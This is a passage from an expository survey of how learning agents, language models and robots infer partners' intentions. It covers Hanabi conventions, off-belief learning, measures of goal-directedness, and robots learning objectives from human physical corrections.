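Agents can also form misleading expectations about partners while learning to cooperate with them. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. The agents shared a reward and learned together over 100,000 episodes.

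The agents developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, they covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. Agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99% of those episodes, and agents 1 and 2 each went to their own favourite in about three-quarters of them. This simple convention worked as long as the partners stayed the same.

The researchers then paired each trained agent with two partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks. They called these partners "Sheldons" because each had its own spot. The agent only had to take the remaining landmark. The table gives the share of episodes, from the same run, in which the three covered all the landmarks.

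| Trained agent | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

All three did well when their favourite landmark was free. When only their least favourite was left, they almost always failed, even though their partners were as predictable as possible.

The agents' networks contained some information about their partners' destinations. Matiisen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict them from the activity in an agent's first hidden layer, and it was right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For this test they used agents trained with a different procedure, because the original agents' habits made their destinations too easy to guess. The result doesn't show that the agents used this information to choose their own destinations.

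The failures with Sheldons are therefore weak evidence that the agents misread intent. An agent may have expected its partners to leave its favourite free, or it may have gone there without predicting anything. Either way, it relied more on what it had learned with its old partners than on the evidence in front of it.

Shuffling the order in which each agent perceived its partners kept the agent from relying on a particular partner's habits. Agents trained this way did about equally well with each other and with Sheldons. Training with several versions of each agent improved results with trained partners but did not close the gap.

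### Testing one model of a partner

More varied training reduces the risk that an agent will meet a partner unlike those it trained on, but cannot eliminate it, so the agent also needs a way to notice when its model does not fit. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) explains that an agent cannot reject a model outright if the model gave every observed action a nonzero probability, so the agent can't simply wait for an action that its model rules out.

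Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, describe a statistical test for this purpose, which they first published in 2015. It works as follows:

1. The agent records its partner's actions. At each step, it also draws an action from its own model of the partner.
2. It scores how well the real and simulated sequences fit the model, and takes the difference.
3. It repeats the calculation with many other simulated sequences in place of the real one, to learn how large the difference tends to be by chance.
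4. It rejects the model if the real difference would be too improbable.

One of their scores divides the model's probability for each observed action by its probability for the most likely action, and averages the results. Suppose the model predicts that the partner will move right 80% of the time and left 20%. A move to the right scores 1 and a move to the left scores 0.25. If the model is correct, the average should approach 0.85. A partner that flips a fair coin will average about 0.625, so with enough moves the agent can reject the model.

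The test detects purpose less well when the agent's model is a fair coin. Every action is then equally likely under the model and scores 1, so a partner that always moves right gets the same score as a random one. A second score the researchers used has the same weakness. Their third compares overall action frequencies, so it would detect a partner that always moves right but not one that strictly alternates between right and left.

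Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested the method on partners whose action probabilities changed at random from step to step. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with the correct model and half with a wrong one. With most combinations of scores, the agent judged the model correctly at nearly every step. With frequencies alone, it usually failed to reject wrong models, because the changing probabilities averaged out to the same even distribution for every partner. The earlier tests that Albrecht and Stone describe may have the same weakness, because they compare a model's probabilities with average frequencies over a window of past actions.

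The results were worse with partners that adapted to the agent. The tests used 78 simple games and three kinds of adaptive partner. The agent rarely rejected a correct model but often kept a wrong one, because its behaviour never provoked the responses that would have exposed the error. The level-2 receiver in the ultimatum game keeps its false belief for the same reason. When the agent acted at random, it explored more of its partner's behaviour and detected wrong models more often. It still had trouble with partners controlled by neural networks, some of which behaved almost identically.

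The test also requires stronger evidence to reject a model than its threshold of 0.01 suggests. To save computation, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy replaced the usual p-value with the ratio of the probability density at the observed difference to the peak density. If the differences follow a normal distribution, this ratio falls below 0.01 only when the observed difference is about three standard deviations from the mean, where a conventional p-value would be about 0.002. This stricter standard makes the test less likely to reject correct models but slower to reject wrong ones, including those that falsely attribute a purpose to the other agent.

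### Goal or reflex?

A partner may still have a goal after an observer rules out one candidate, so *Agents and Devices* compares two broad explanations of behaviour. The partner is either a "device" that reacts to its immediate surroundings or an "agent" that pursues a goal. Both explanations start with a probability of one half.

The researchers tested the method in a small grid with four coloured balloons. The device explanation covered every way of choosing the next move based on the last move and what was directly ahead. The agent explanation covered systems that headed for one of the balloons but made an unhelpful move with some probability ε, which the observer had to infer. In the table, a lower number means a better fit, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

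| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The method inferred a goal from the slow route because even an inefficient journey to a distant balloon would be unlikely without one. The figure of 30.3 for the system that switched balloons comes from a version in which agents could change goals. When the agent had to keep one goal, the figure was 92.1, and the device explanation fitted better.

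For the random system, the method rightly preferred the device explanation, giving it a probability of 92% and the agent explanation 8%, but neither fits well. With four equally likely moves, the random process that produced the behaviour would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6. If the observer had considered that process as a third explanation with the same prior, the random process would have received about 95% of the probability, the device 5% and the agent 0.4%.

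The comparison has no "neither" option, so the 92% does not mean that the observer found good evidence of a reflex. The 8% is also hard to interpret, because the best-fitting value of ε was around 0.6, so even the agent explanation described a system that made more unhelpful moves than helpful ones. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* adds that the original tests covered only small grids, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

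### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use pure chance as the baseline. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the amount by which a goal improves predictions of a system's behaviour over a uniform guess. For a single decision, it is:

max over β of average [ln P(action | goal, β) − ln (1 / number of actions)]

The first term uses the softmax, where β again determines how consistently the system pursues the goal. The measure uses the β that best predicts the system's behaviour, so a system can count as goal-directed without being competent.

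In one example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its move has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a guess of 50%. Its goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any uniformly random policy, whatever goal the observer proposes. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its move equally well.

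In a larger test, MacDermott and colleagues measured how goal-directed agents were in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top. An agent's score fell towards zero as they made its actions more random. The score for the agent's actual goal also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still acted optimally, because reaching a goal is poor evidence of purpose if it is easy to reach by accident.

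An observer that sees only a limited number of actions will tend to overestimate how goal-directed a random system is. If a random mouse chooses the cheese in 10 of 16 trials, its estimated score is about 0.03, although its true score is 0. Scores cannot fall below 0, so no underestimates balance these overestimates. MacDermott and colleagues describe the estimate from observed behaviour as unbiased, but it is biased upward when the observer also uses that behaviour to choose β. The error shrinks with more observations but tends to be larger if the observer can also choose among many goals.

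The choice of goals matters even when the observer knows the system's exact policy. If the observer allows goals about the actions themselves, any system that always acts the same way gets the maximum score. If one of Rabinowitz and colleagues' agents always moved left, it would count as fully committed to moving left, even if it had no reward to pursue. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would not be very insightful.

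A low score does not prove that a system lacks a goal. The observer may have overlooked the outcome the system is pursuing, or the system may have a good reason to be unpredictable. For example, a professional rock-paper-scissors player who randomises perfectly would score zero.

The measure also requires access to the environment, because the observer must work out how other policies would fare there. Its value can change greatly with circumstances, so two almost identical systems may receive very different scores if one different action at the start leads them into different situations.

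### Learned theory of mind in 2026

Recent neural observers describe their partners in more readable terms than ToMnet, but many still assume a familiar kind of partner. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built an agent that chooses among specialised strategies according to its partner's intentions. They trained a pool of partners for Overcooked and grouped those that worked well together. For each group, they then trained one strategy and one network that predicts what partners in that group intend to do next, such as fetch an onion. They trained another network to predict the intentions of partners from all the groups.

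When the agent meets a new partner, it finds the group network whose predictions are closest to the general network's and uses the corresponding strategy. In tests with ten new partners, this method matched or outperformed a single all-purpose strategy in six of seven kitchens when the agent could see everything, and in all seven when it could not. In the most difficult kitchen, the method improved more than the single strategy did as the training pool grew from 5 to 75 partners.

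The agent always chooses the closest group, even if none is close. It also compares the networks' predictions with each other, not with what the partner does next. If all the networks wrongly predict that a random partner is about to fetch an onion, their agreement will look like a good match. The new partners in the main tests had all learned to cook for rewards, so Ni and colleagues' results do not show how often this happens. A test like Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's could give the agent grounds to reject every group.

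Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a network to infer simulated pedestrians' beliefs and desires separately. The pedestrians chose among 24 places in six categories. All the places were open, but a pedestrian might wrongly believe that some were closed. Because the researchers had created these beliefs and preferences, they could use the true values to train the network and check its inferences.

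The network predicted destinations better than one that saw only the current walk, and researchers could inspect and edit its inferences. When they changed a pedestrian's inferred preference, the predicted destination shifted to places of the new type. Marking a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs lowered its predicted probability as a destination, although the effect was complex.

Doering and colleagues state that their method assumes that beliefs, desires and intentions drive behaviour, and that pedestrians take roughly the shortest route. They write that if behaviour lacks this structure, the targets of the inference "are not well-defined". The network will still produce a set of beliefs and desires for a person who wanders at random.

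Chance can mislead the network even when a pedestrian fits these assumptions. The network infers that someone believes a place is closed partly by comparing older habits with recent ones, and it uses five recent walks. A woman who visits a café on 30% of her walks has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of missing it five times in a row, even if she knows it is open. A well-calibrated network would allow for such gaps, and the simulator could test whether this one does, because it records what each pedestrian actually believes. Adding pedestrians who choose every turn at random would test over-attribution more directly, since any destination the network confidently inferred for them would be false.

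## Reading messages into a partner's moves in Hanabi

Unlike the simulated pedestrians, who were not trying to tell their observer anything, players in the card game Hanabi choose moves partly for what their partner will conclude from them. An agent that ignores its partner's intentions therefore loses information, but one that looks for them may infer messages its partner did not send.

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players, who score as a team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team builds one stack per colour in ascending order. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

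- Play a card. If it comes next in its colour, the team scores a point. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which recovers one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Spend a token on a hint, which names a colour or a number and points out every card of that kind in the partner's hand.

A perfect score is 25. In most research, a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) call the literal content of a hint "grounded" information. If a player points to a card and says "green", the card is green. But if the partners name a colour only when the card can be played, "green" also means "playable". This is a convention, a regularity between partners that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Agents that train together develop such conventions without discussing them.

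### Meaning as a likelihood ratio

Suppose your partner has just told you that one of your cards is green. From the other cards in view, you know that it is either a green 2, which would score a point, or a green 4, which would cost a life. The deck contains two copies of each and you have seen none of them, so the literal content of the hint leaves you with even odds. Anything more depends on how often your partner would have given this hint in each case:

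P(2 | hint) / P(4 | hint) = P(hint | 2) / P(hint | 4)

| Partner | Hints if it is the 2 | Hints if it is the 4 | Probability of the 2 after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names colours to say "play this" | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Hints at random | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Names colours to say "keep this" | 10% | 90% | 10% |

If you assume the first kind of partner, you will be 90% sure that the card is playable. If your partner is actually random, playing it loses a life half the time, and you have read intent into a hint that had none. If your partner is the third kind, playing it loses a life nine times out of ten, because the partner meant something different from what you inferred. In both cases, you assumed the wrong policy. A trained agent's assumption comes from the partners it trained with.

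### Exploration as a false signal

A learning agent's partners regularly act at random in order to explore. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how this affects what a move can convey. They assumed that an agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes its "greedy" action, the one it currently estimates to be best.

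Let m be the observer's prior probability that the partner is in a situation where the observed action is its greedy one, and let n be the number of available actions. The probability that the action came from exploration is then

w = (ε/n) / (ε/n + (1 − ε)m)

The observer's new belief is a mixture of what it believed before the action, with weight w, and what it would believe if the action were certainly deliberate, with weight 1 − w. Hu and Foerster describe this as blurring the inference. If ε = 1, the observer learns nothing from the action.

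In two-player Hanabi, a player has at most 20 actions. Suppose ε is 10%. If the partner would deliberately give a certain hint in half of the situations the observer considers possible, the probability that the hint came from exploration is about 1%. If the partner would give it in only 1% of those situations, the probability is about 36%. Exploration therefore interferes most with unusual messages, which may make it harder for partners to establish a new convention.

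An observer that assumed no exploration would misread the unusual hint in over a third of cases.

The Simplified Action Decoder removes this uncertainty during training by showing each agent both the action its partner carried out and the greedy action the partner would have taken without exploring. Suppose the partner's greedy action was a discard, but exploration made it give a hint about green. The observer learns from the hint that its card is green, because hints are always true, but it draws its other conclusions about the hidden cards from the discard. After training, the agents stop exploring and always carry out the greedy action, so they no longer need the extra information. The participants in Rand and colleagues' experiment had a similar advantage when they could see both the intended and the actual move.

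Hu and Foerster first tested the idea in a small game where each player holds a private card. The first player can reveal its card only through its choice of action. Players can always earn 8 points without communicating and 10 if they communicate perfectly. Ordinary learners averaged about 9.5, and learners that also saw greedy actions averaged 9.97.

The gains in Hanabi were smaller. Over 13 training runs, the average score was 23.87 with two players and 22.06 with five, compared with 23.83 and 21.18 for an otherwise similar agent. The share of perfect games with five players was 7.2%, compared with 2.3% for the other agent. There was no improvement with three players. The exploration rates in these experiments ranged from 10% down to almost zero, so there may have been little noise to remove.

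Seeing greedy actions helps agents learn a convention, but the convention can still be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues tested 12 agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play, where each agent plays with one from a separate training run. A team scores zero after three failed plays, which a few misread hints can cause.

### Off-belief learning, step by step

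Research on zero-shot coordination tries to build agents that can cooperate with partners they have never trained with. Off-belief learning, the method Hu and colleagues proposed, controls how much an agent may infer from its partner's past moves. It has four steps:

1. Choose a base policy. The simplest one picks every action at random.
2. Interpret the past. The agent works out which hidden cards are probable on the assumption that the base policy made all earlier moves. A random partner would name green as readily for a 4 as for a 2, so the hint means only that the card is green.
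3. Optimise the future. The agent learns to choose the actions that will earn most if all players follow the new policy from now on.
4. Repeat. The new policy becomes the base policy for the next level.

The value of an action is therefore

value = average of (reward now + future score under the new policy)

where the average runs over the hidden cards, weighted by their probability under the base policy. To estimate it in Hanabi, the researchers trained a network to guess the agent's own hand as if the base policy had made the past moves. At each turn, the program draws an imaginary hand from this network, simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply, and learns from the result.

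The agent thus assumes that past moves were random but future ones will be competent, whereas a level-1 player in a standard cognitive hierarchy expects its partner to keep acting at random. Hu and colleagues showed why this difference matters in a game with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a barrier hides from Bob. She can turn on a light for Bob without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains half a point.

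Agents trained in self-play used the light as a code. In cross-play, about half the pairs had matching codes and scored 10, while the rest scored −10. Level-1 players in the cognitive hierarchy took the single point because they assumed Bob would guess at random, which would make spending 5 points to show him the animal a waste. Level-1 agents trained by off-belief learning removed the barrier and scored 5 with every partner. They expected the light to mean nothing to Bob, but expected him to answer correctly once he could see the animal.

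Hu and colleagues proved that, in games where players take turns, a given base policy leads to exactly one new policy if the amount of randomness in its choices is fixed. Agents from separate training runs should therefore agree. In practice, training errors can accumulate, and the higher levels diverged between runs in the cat-and-dog game.

Inference about intent returns gradually as the levels increase. Level-1 agents use their hints to share useful facts, so a level-2 agent takes a hint as evidence that the card is useful. If its partner avoids a move that looks good, the level-2 agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. The agent bases these inferences on what a sensible partner would do rather than on accidents of a particular training run.

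The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Other-Play is an earlier method that stops agents from basing conventions on interchangeable features, such as card colours. K-level reasoning is a form of cognitive hierarchy. The human-like partner is a network trained to imitate how people play in online games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-like partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
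| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The agents in the first row have a different network design, so that row is not directly comparable. Still, the gap between 24 and 2.5 is far larger than differences in design are likely to explain.

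The benefit of higher levels depended on the partner. With a partner that relied on colour hints, the score rose from 13.2 at level 1 to 21.8 at level 4. With one that relied on number hints, it rose from 10.8 at level 1 to 16.0 at level 2, then fell to 14.5 at level 4. Agents at the higher levels had learned to treat colour hints as an instruction to play, so they may have applied the wrong convention to the other partner's hints.

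### What a literal reader misses

An agent that reads no intent into its partner's moves also misses the signals its partner sends. The level-1 agent scores about three points less in self-play than the level-4 agent. In the earlier example, it would usually wait for a second hint before playing the green card, and hints are limited. It knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards it played.

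In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) stopped trained level-5 agents from playing any card if hints had revealed only its colour. Hu and colleagues had released agents at this level but not reported on them. With this restriction, the average score fell by 5.8 points from 24.1. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked such plays only immediately after the hint, the score fell by 2.0 points, because the agents often played the same cards a little later. The researchers did not retrain the agents, and retraining might have helped them compensate better.

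A partner's silence can also be informative. When level-1 agents played their newest card without having received a hint about it, they failed 13.9 percentage points more often than expected from the visible cards and earlier hints. A likely reason is that partners tend to point out playable cards, which makes an unmentioned card less likely than average to be playable, but a literal reader cannot infer this from silence.

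### Measuring meaning beyond the literal

The extra meaning is measurable because Hanabi's literal information is exact. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, wrote a program that considers every hand consistent with the hints and the visible cards, and calculates the probability that a play will fail. They define the convention gap as

gap = average predicted failure rate − observed failure rate

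The green card has a predicted failure rate of 50%. If players in that position fail only 10% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points.

| Players | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of rule-based programs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
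| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The off-belief agents played with copies of themselves. Level 5 agents took three times as much literal risk as level 1 agents and failed less than half as often. The human pairs came from a website whose community teaches conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap.

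Most of the level-5 gap comes from a single convention. Starting from a random base policy, the agents learned to treat a colour hint as a signal to play the hinted card. Fukushima and Puphal found that 40% of the agents' plays came immediately after a colour hint about the card. These plays had a predicted failure rate of 41.1% but failed only 0.8% of the time, and they accounted for three-quarters of the total gap.

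Experienced human players also use hints about one card to tell a partner to play another. When they played a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about a different card, the predicted failure rate was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Such plays would look reckless to a player who didn't know the convention. Level-5 agents almost never made them.

### A gap without a mind reader

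Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap tends to zero when the shuffle is fair, the player knows only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal content. A partner that names the colour of a randomly chosen card meets the last condition. In simulations that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points over about two million plays.

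If the first two conditions hold, a lasting gap shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, but not that the player worked out what the partner intended. The researchers demonstrated this with a rule-based receiver that plays whichever card a hint points to. It had a gap of 15.5 points when paired with a partner that gives hints about playable cards, even though it had no model of that partner. Its rule worked only because the partner chose suitable cards.

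The 21.7 points at level 5 could therefore come from a similar habit, acquired in training. But an agent could also understand its partner perfectly and still have a gap of zero if it plays only cards that are certain to succeed. Swapping partners would be a more revealing test, because an agent that infers intentions should, after some experience, stop acting on hints from a partner that gives them at random, while an agent with a fixed rule would keep acting on them.

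Data from an earlier experiment come close to such a test. In each game, a person played with one of three randomly assigned programs. Two of them chose hints to get the person to take particular actions. The third, called Outer, gave informative hints regardless of how the person might respond. People's plays were predicted to fail at similar rates with all three programs, between 38% and 41%. They actually failed 14% and 18% of the time with the first two, but 34% with Outer. When people played a card straight after a hint, the play failed about 8% of the time with the first two and 31% with Outer.

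People may have over-attributed intent by taking Outer's hints as requests to play. But they failed 6.2 points less often than predicted, so they were not wrong to see some extra information in the hints. The card that was safest by the hints' literal content would have failed 36% of the time, so their choices were not much worse than that. Fukushima and colleagues analysed people's moves but not their beliefs, so the explanation remains open.

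### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models can assume that they share a convention without having trained together. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models a written description of the cat-and-dog game and told them to play well with independently developed partners. The best policy is again to remove the barrier, which guarantees 5 points, but pairs of different models averaged well below that.

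In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "light on" for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, concluded that "light on" naturally meant a dog.

The payoffs determine how confident a player should be before relying on the light. Bob should guess rather than take his half point if he is more than 52.5% sure of the animal. Alice should signal rather than remove the barrier only if she expects Bob to guess correctly more than 75% of the time. A wrong guess by Bob may therefore reflect only a slight belief in a shared code, while Alice needs a strong belief to justify signalling. However, the models may not have reasoned this way, since Hayler and colleagues also observed a strong reluctance to give up the 5 points.

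Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on, whichever animal they saw, so their signal contained no information. Yet when Qwen3-Max-Thinking played Bob, it guessed "cat" when the light was on. If its partner was a copy of itself, the odds were still 50:50, and it should have taken the half point. This is a fairly direct case of reading a message into an empty signal, although Hayler and colleagues caution that the game cannot separate weak reasoning about a partner from a failure to notice that no convention exists.

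Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. After being told this, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. It behaved as if a copy could interpret the light, even though its own use of the light was uninformative.

More reasoning hurt one model and helped another. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 with low reasoning effort to 0.9 with high effort, as it more often inferred a convention that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 removed the barrier in 0% of trials with low effort and 74% with high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in no more than 11% of trials at any setting, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B nearly always removed it.

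The same mistake appeared in a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card should eventually be played, but the player giving the hint had not followed that rule. Hayler and colleagues report that in a separate benchmark using full Hanabi, the strongest language models averaged about 15 points. They averaged this even though a program made deductions for them and they kept their points when they ran out of lives.

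Hayler and colleagues' remedy was a short set of written principles that all developers could include in their agents' instructions. Agents that follow them avoid any signalling code that they could replace with an equivalent one. In a test with four models, every pairing then removed the barrier and scored 5 in all five of its games. Examples of successful coordination in other games helped much less. The principles did not improve scores in the reduced version of Hanabi.

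The principles also made agents too cautious when a convention was possible. In a ten-round version of the signalling game, players can agree on a code early and use it for the rest. Without the principles, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, no pair failed, but both scored exactly 50 because they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round. Hayler and colleagues note that an agent trained with off-belief learning would behave similarly if it treated the history as random, since it would ignore a code even after its partner had used it consistently.

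## Robots that learn goals from imperfect human corrections

People who correct a robot by pushing its arm have no shared code with it, unlike experienced Hanabi players, who share one with each other. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee over a table and a woman presses down on its arm. She may want it to carry cups lower, or she may have stumbled. She may also want it to hold the cup upright, which is a preference the robot cannot represent, and she may have pressed the arm down while turning the cup. The robot measures much the same force in each case and has to decide what to learn from it.

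Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's objective from their behaviour. Engineers use it because they cannot foresee everything a household robot's user will care about.

### The noisily rational person

Most of these methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose actions by the same softmax as an agent with decision noise. The value of an action now depends on the goal the robot is considering, and β measures how rational the robot assumes the person is.

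Suppose the woman can either press the arm down or leave it alone. Pressing is worth one unit more than doing nothing if she wants the cup lower, and one unit less if she is content with its height, because it takes effort and spoils a good path. Before the push, the robot puts the probability that she wants the cup lower at 10%.

| β | Presses if she wants it lower | Presses if she is content | Robot's belief that she wants it lower |
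|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 45% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 94% |

A robot with β fixed at 5 almost completely revises its belief about the goal after one push. If people often bump into the arm, or push it for reasons the robot does not know, then 5 is far too high and the robot reaches 94% by reading too much intent into the push. This is the same mistake as assuming too little noise in the prisoner's dilemma.

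The robot can protect itself by treating β as unknown. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for β = 5 and β = 0. One push now raises its belief that she wants the cup lower to only 25%, because the probability that β = 0 rises to 83%. The robot can still learn a preference with more evidence. If she pushes at five opportunities in a row, the belief reaches 78%.

### Learning less from a push it cannot explain

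Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied this idea to a real robot arm with seven joints. The robot's objective is a weighted sum of features of its path, such as the cup's distance from the table. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot calculates how the push would bend its planned path and compares the features of the two paths. The standard method then changes each weight by

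new weight = old weight − α × (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path)

where α sets the speed of learning. If α is 1 and the push reduces the total distance from the table by 0.5, the penalty for distance rises by 0.5. The rule makes this change even if the person was only trying to straighten the cup.

Bobu and colleagues' method first checks how efficient the push was. A person who wants the arm lower should push it straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the arm drops a little, she could have lowered it with much less effort, so she probably wanted something else. The robot finds the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, and estimates

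β = k / (2λ × (size of the actual push² − size of the smallest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and the person's push has a squared size of 4. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 3.5, the estimate is 7. If it has a squared size of 0.5, the estimate falls to 1 because most of the effort was wasted.

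The robot compares this estimate with those from earlier pushes, for which the researchers knew what people had been trying to correct, to get a probability that its known features explain the push. It also considers how well the change in features fits its current objective and how well that change fits random variation around the planned path. The robot then multiplies the standard update by the resulting fraction, which is between 0 and 1. If the fraction is 0.1, the penalty in the example rises by 0.05 instead of 0.5.

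The robot cannot tell from a low estimate whether the person slipped or has a preference it cannot represent. The distinction hardly matters for learning, since the robot should leave its weights unchanged in both cases, but it matters a great deal for what the robot does next. In one of Bobu and colleagues' examples, a woman pushes the arm away because she wants it to stay farther from her, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. With the standard method, the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table. The new method avoids that error, but the robot still does not learn to stay away from her.

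In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask when none of the objectives it considers explains the person's input. They suggest that a robot doing a task on its own could instead ignore a push and carry on, but this seems risky when the person may be protecting herself.

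The efficiency check can also fail on accidents. If someone stumbles and falls straight onto the arm, the push would score as very efficient, so the robot would treat it as a clear request to lower the arm.

### Tests with people

To test whether the estimate of β was informative, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the arm once per run while it carried a cup. They told people whether to correct the distance from the table, the distance from the person or the angle of the cup. Afterwards they analysed the pushes as if the robot's model had included only some of these features. The estimates were significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it did not. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still noticeably changed the included ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things that people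 did not intend to teach it.

Twelve people then took part in a live comparison of the two learning rules. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants first watched the faulty path and the path they were to teach, so the researchers knew the correct objective.

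| | Robot knew the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the result from the desired path | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They did not report that the robot was better at completing the task or understanding them. This is expected, since the method only prevents incorrect learning.

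These results are good evidence that a fixed β makes a robot infer preferences people do not have. They are weaker evidence about slips, because the researchers always asked participants to push on purpose. Only 12 people took part, and ten of them had a technical background. With so few participants, a non-significant difference does not establish that the new method has no drawback when the robot's model includes the feature.

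The method also depends on careful calibration of one setting, which determines how widely the features vary when a push has nothing to do with them. If it is far too high or far too low, the robot goes back to learning from every push. Bobu and colleagues used the recorded pushes to help set it and had no automatic way to do so. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, a 2025 paper, raises a related concern, since pushes recorded with one robot may be a poor guide to how people correct a more or less competent one.

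Other recent work studies evidence other than the force of the push. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) examines when people intervene, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) examines changes to the robot's surroundings.

### When another objective happens to fit

In the 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues extended the approach to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm from a shelf to the table. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop) and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Twelve people gave demonstrations in each of four situations.

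When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, the robot assigned nearly equal probability to all objectives and favoured the lowest values of β.

The robot did worse when people again deliberately kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position. Some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop too, and from one of these the robot wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the person was protecting the laptop. Other people's paths passed close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell when it considered all 12 demonstrations together.

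A robot that knows more features is more likely to find one that fits a demonstration by chance. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem, because the robot cannot tell from a single demonstration that an objective is wrong if that objective explains the demonstration well. The robot needs demonstrations varied enough that no wrong objective can explain them all.

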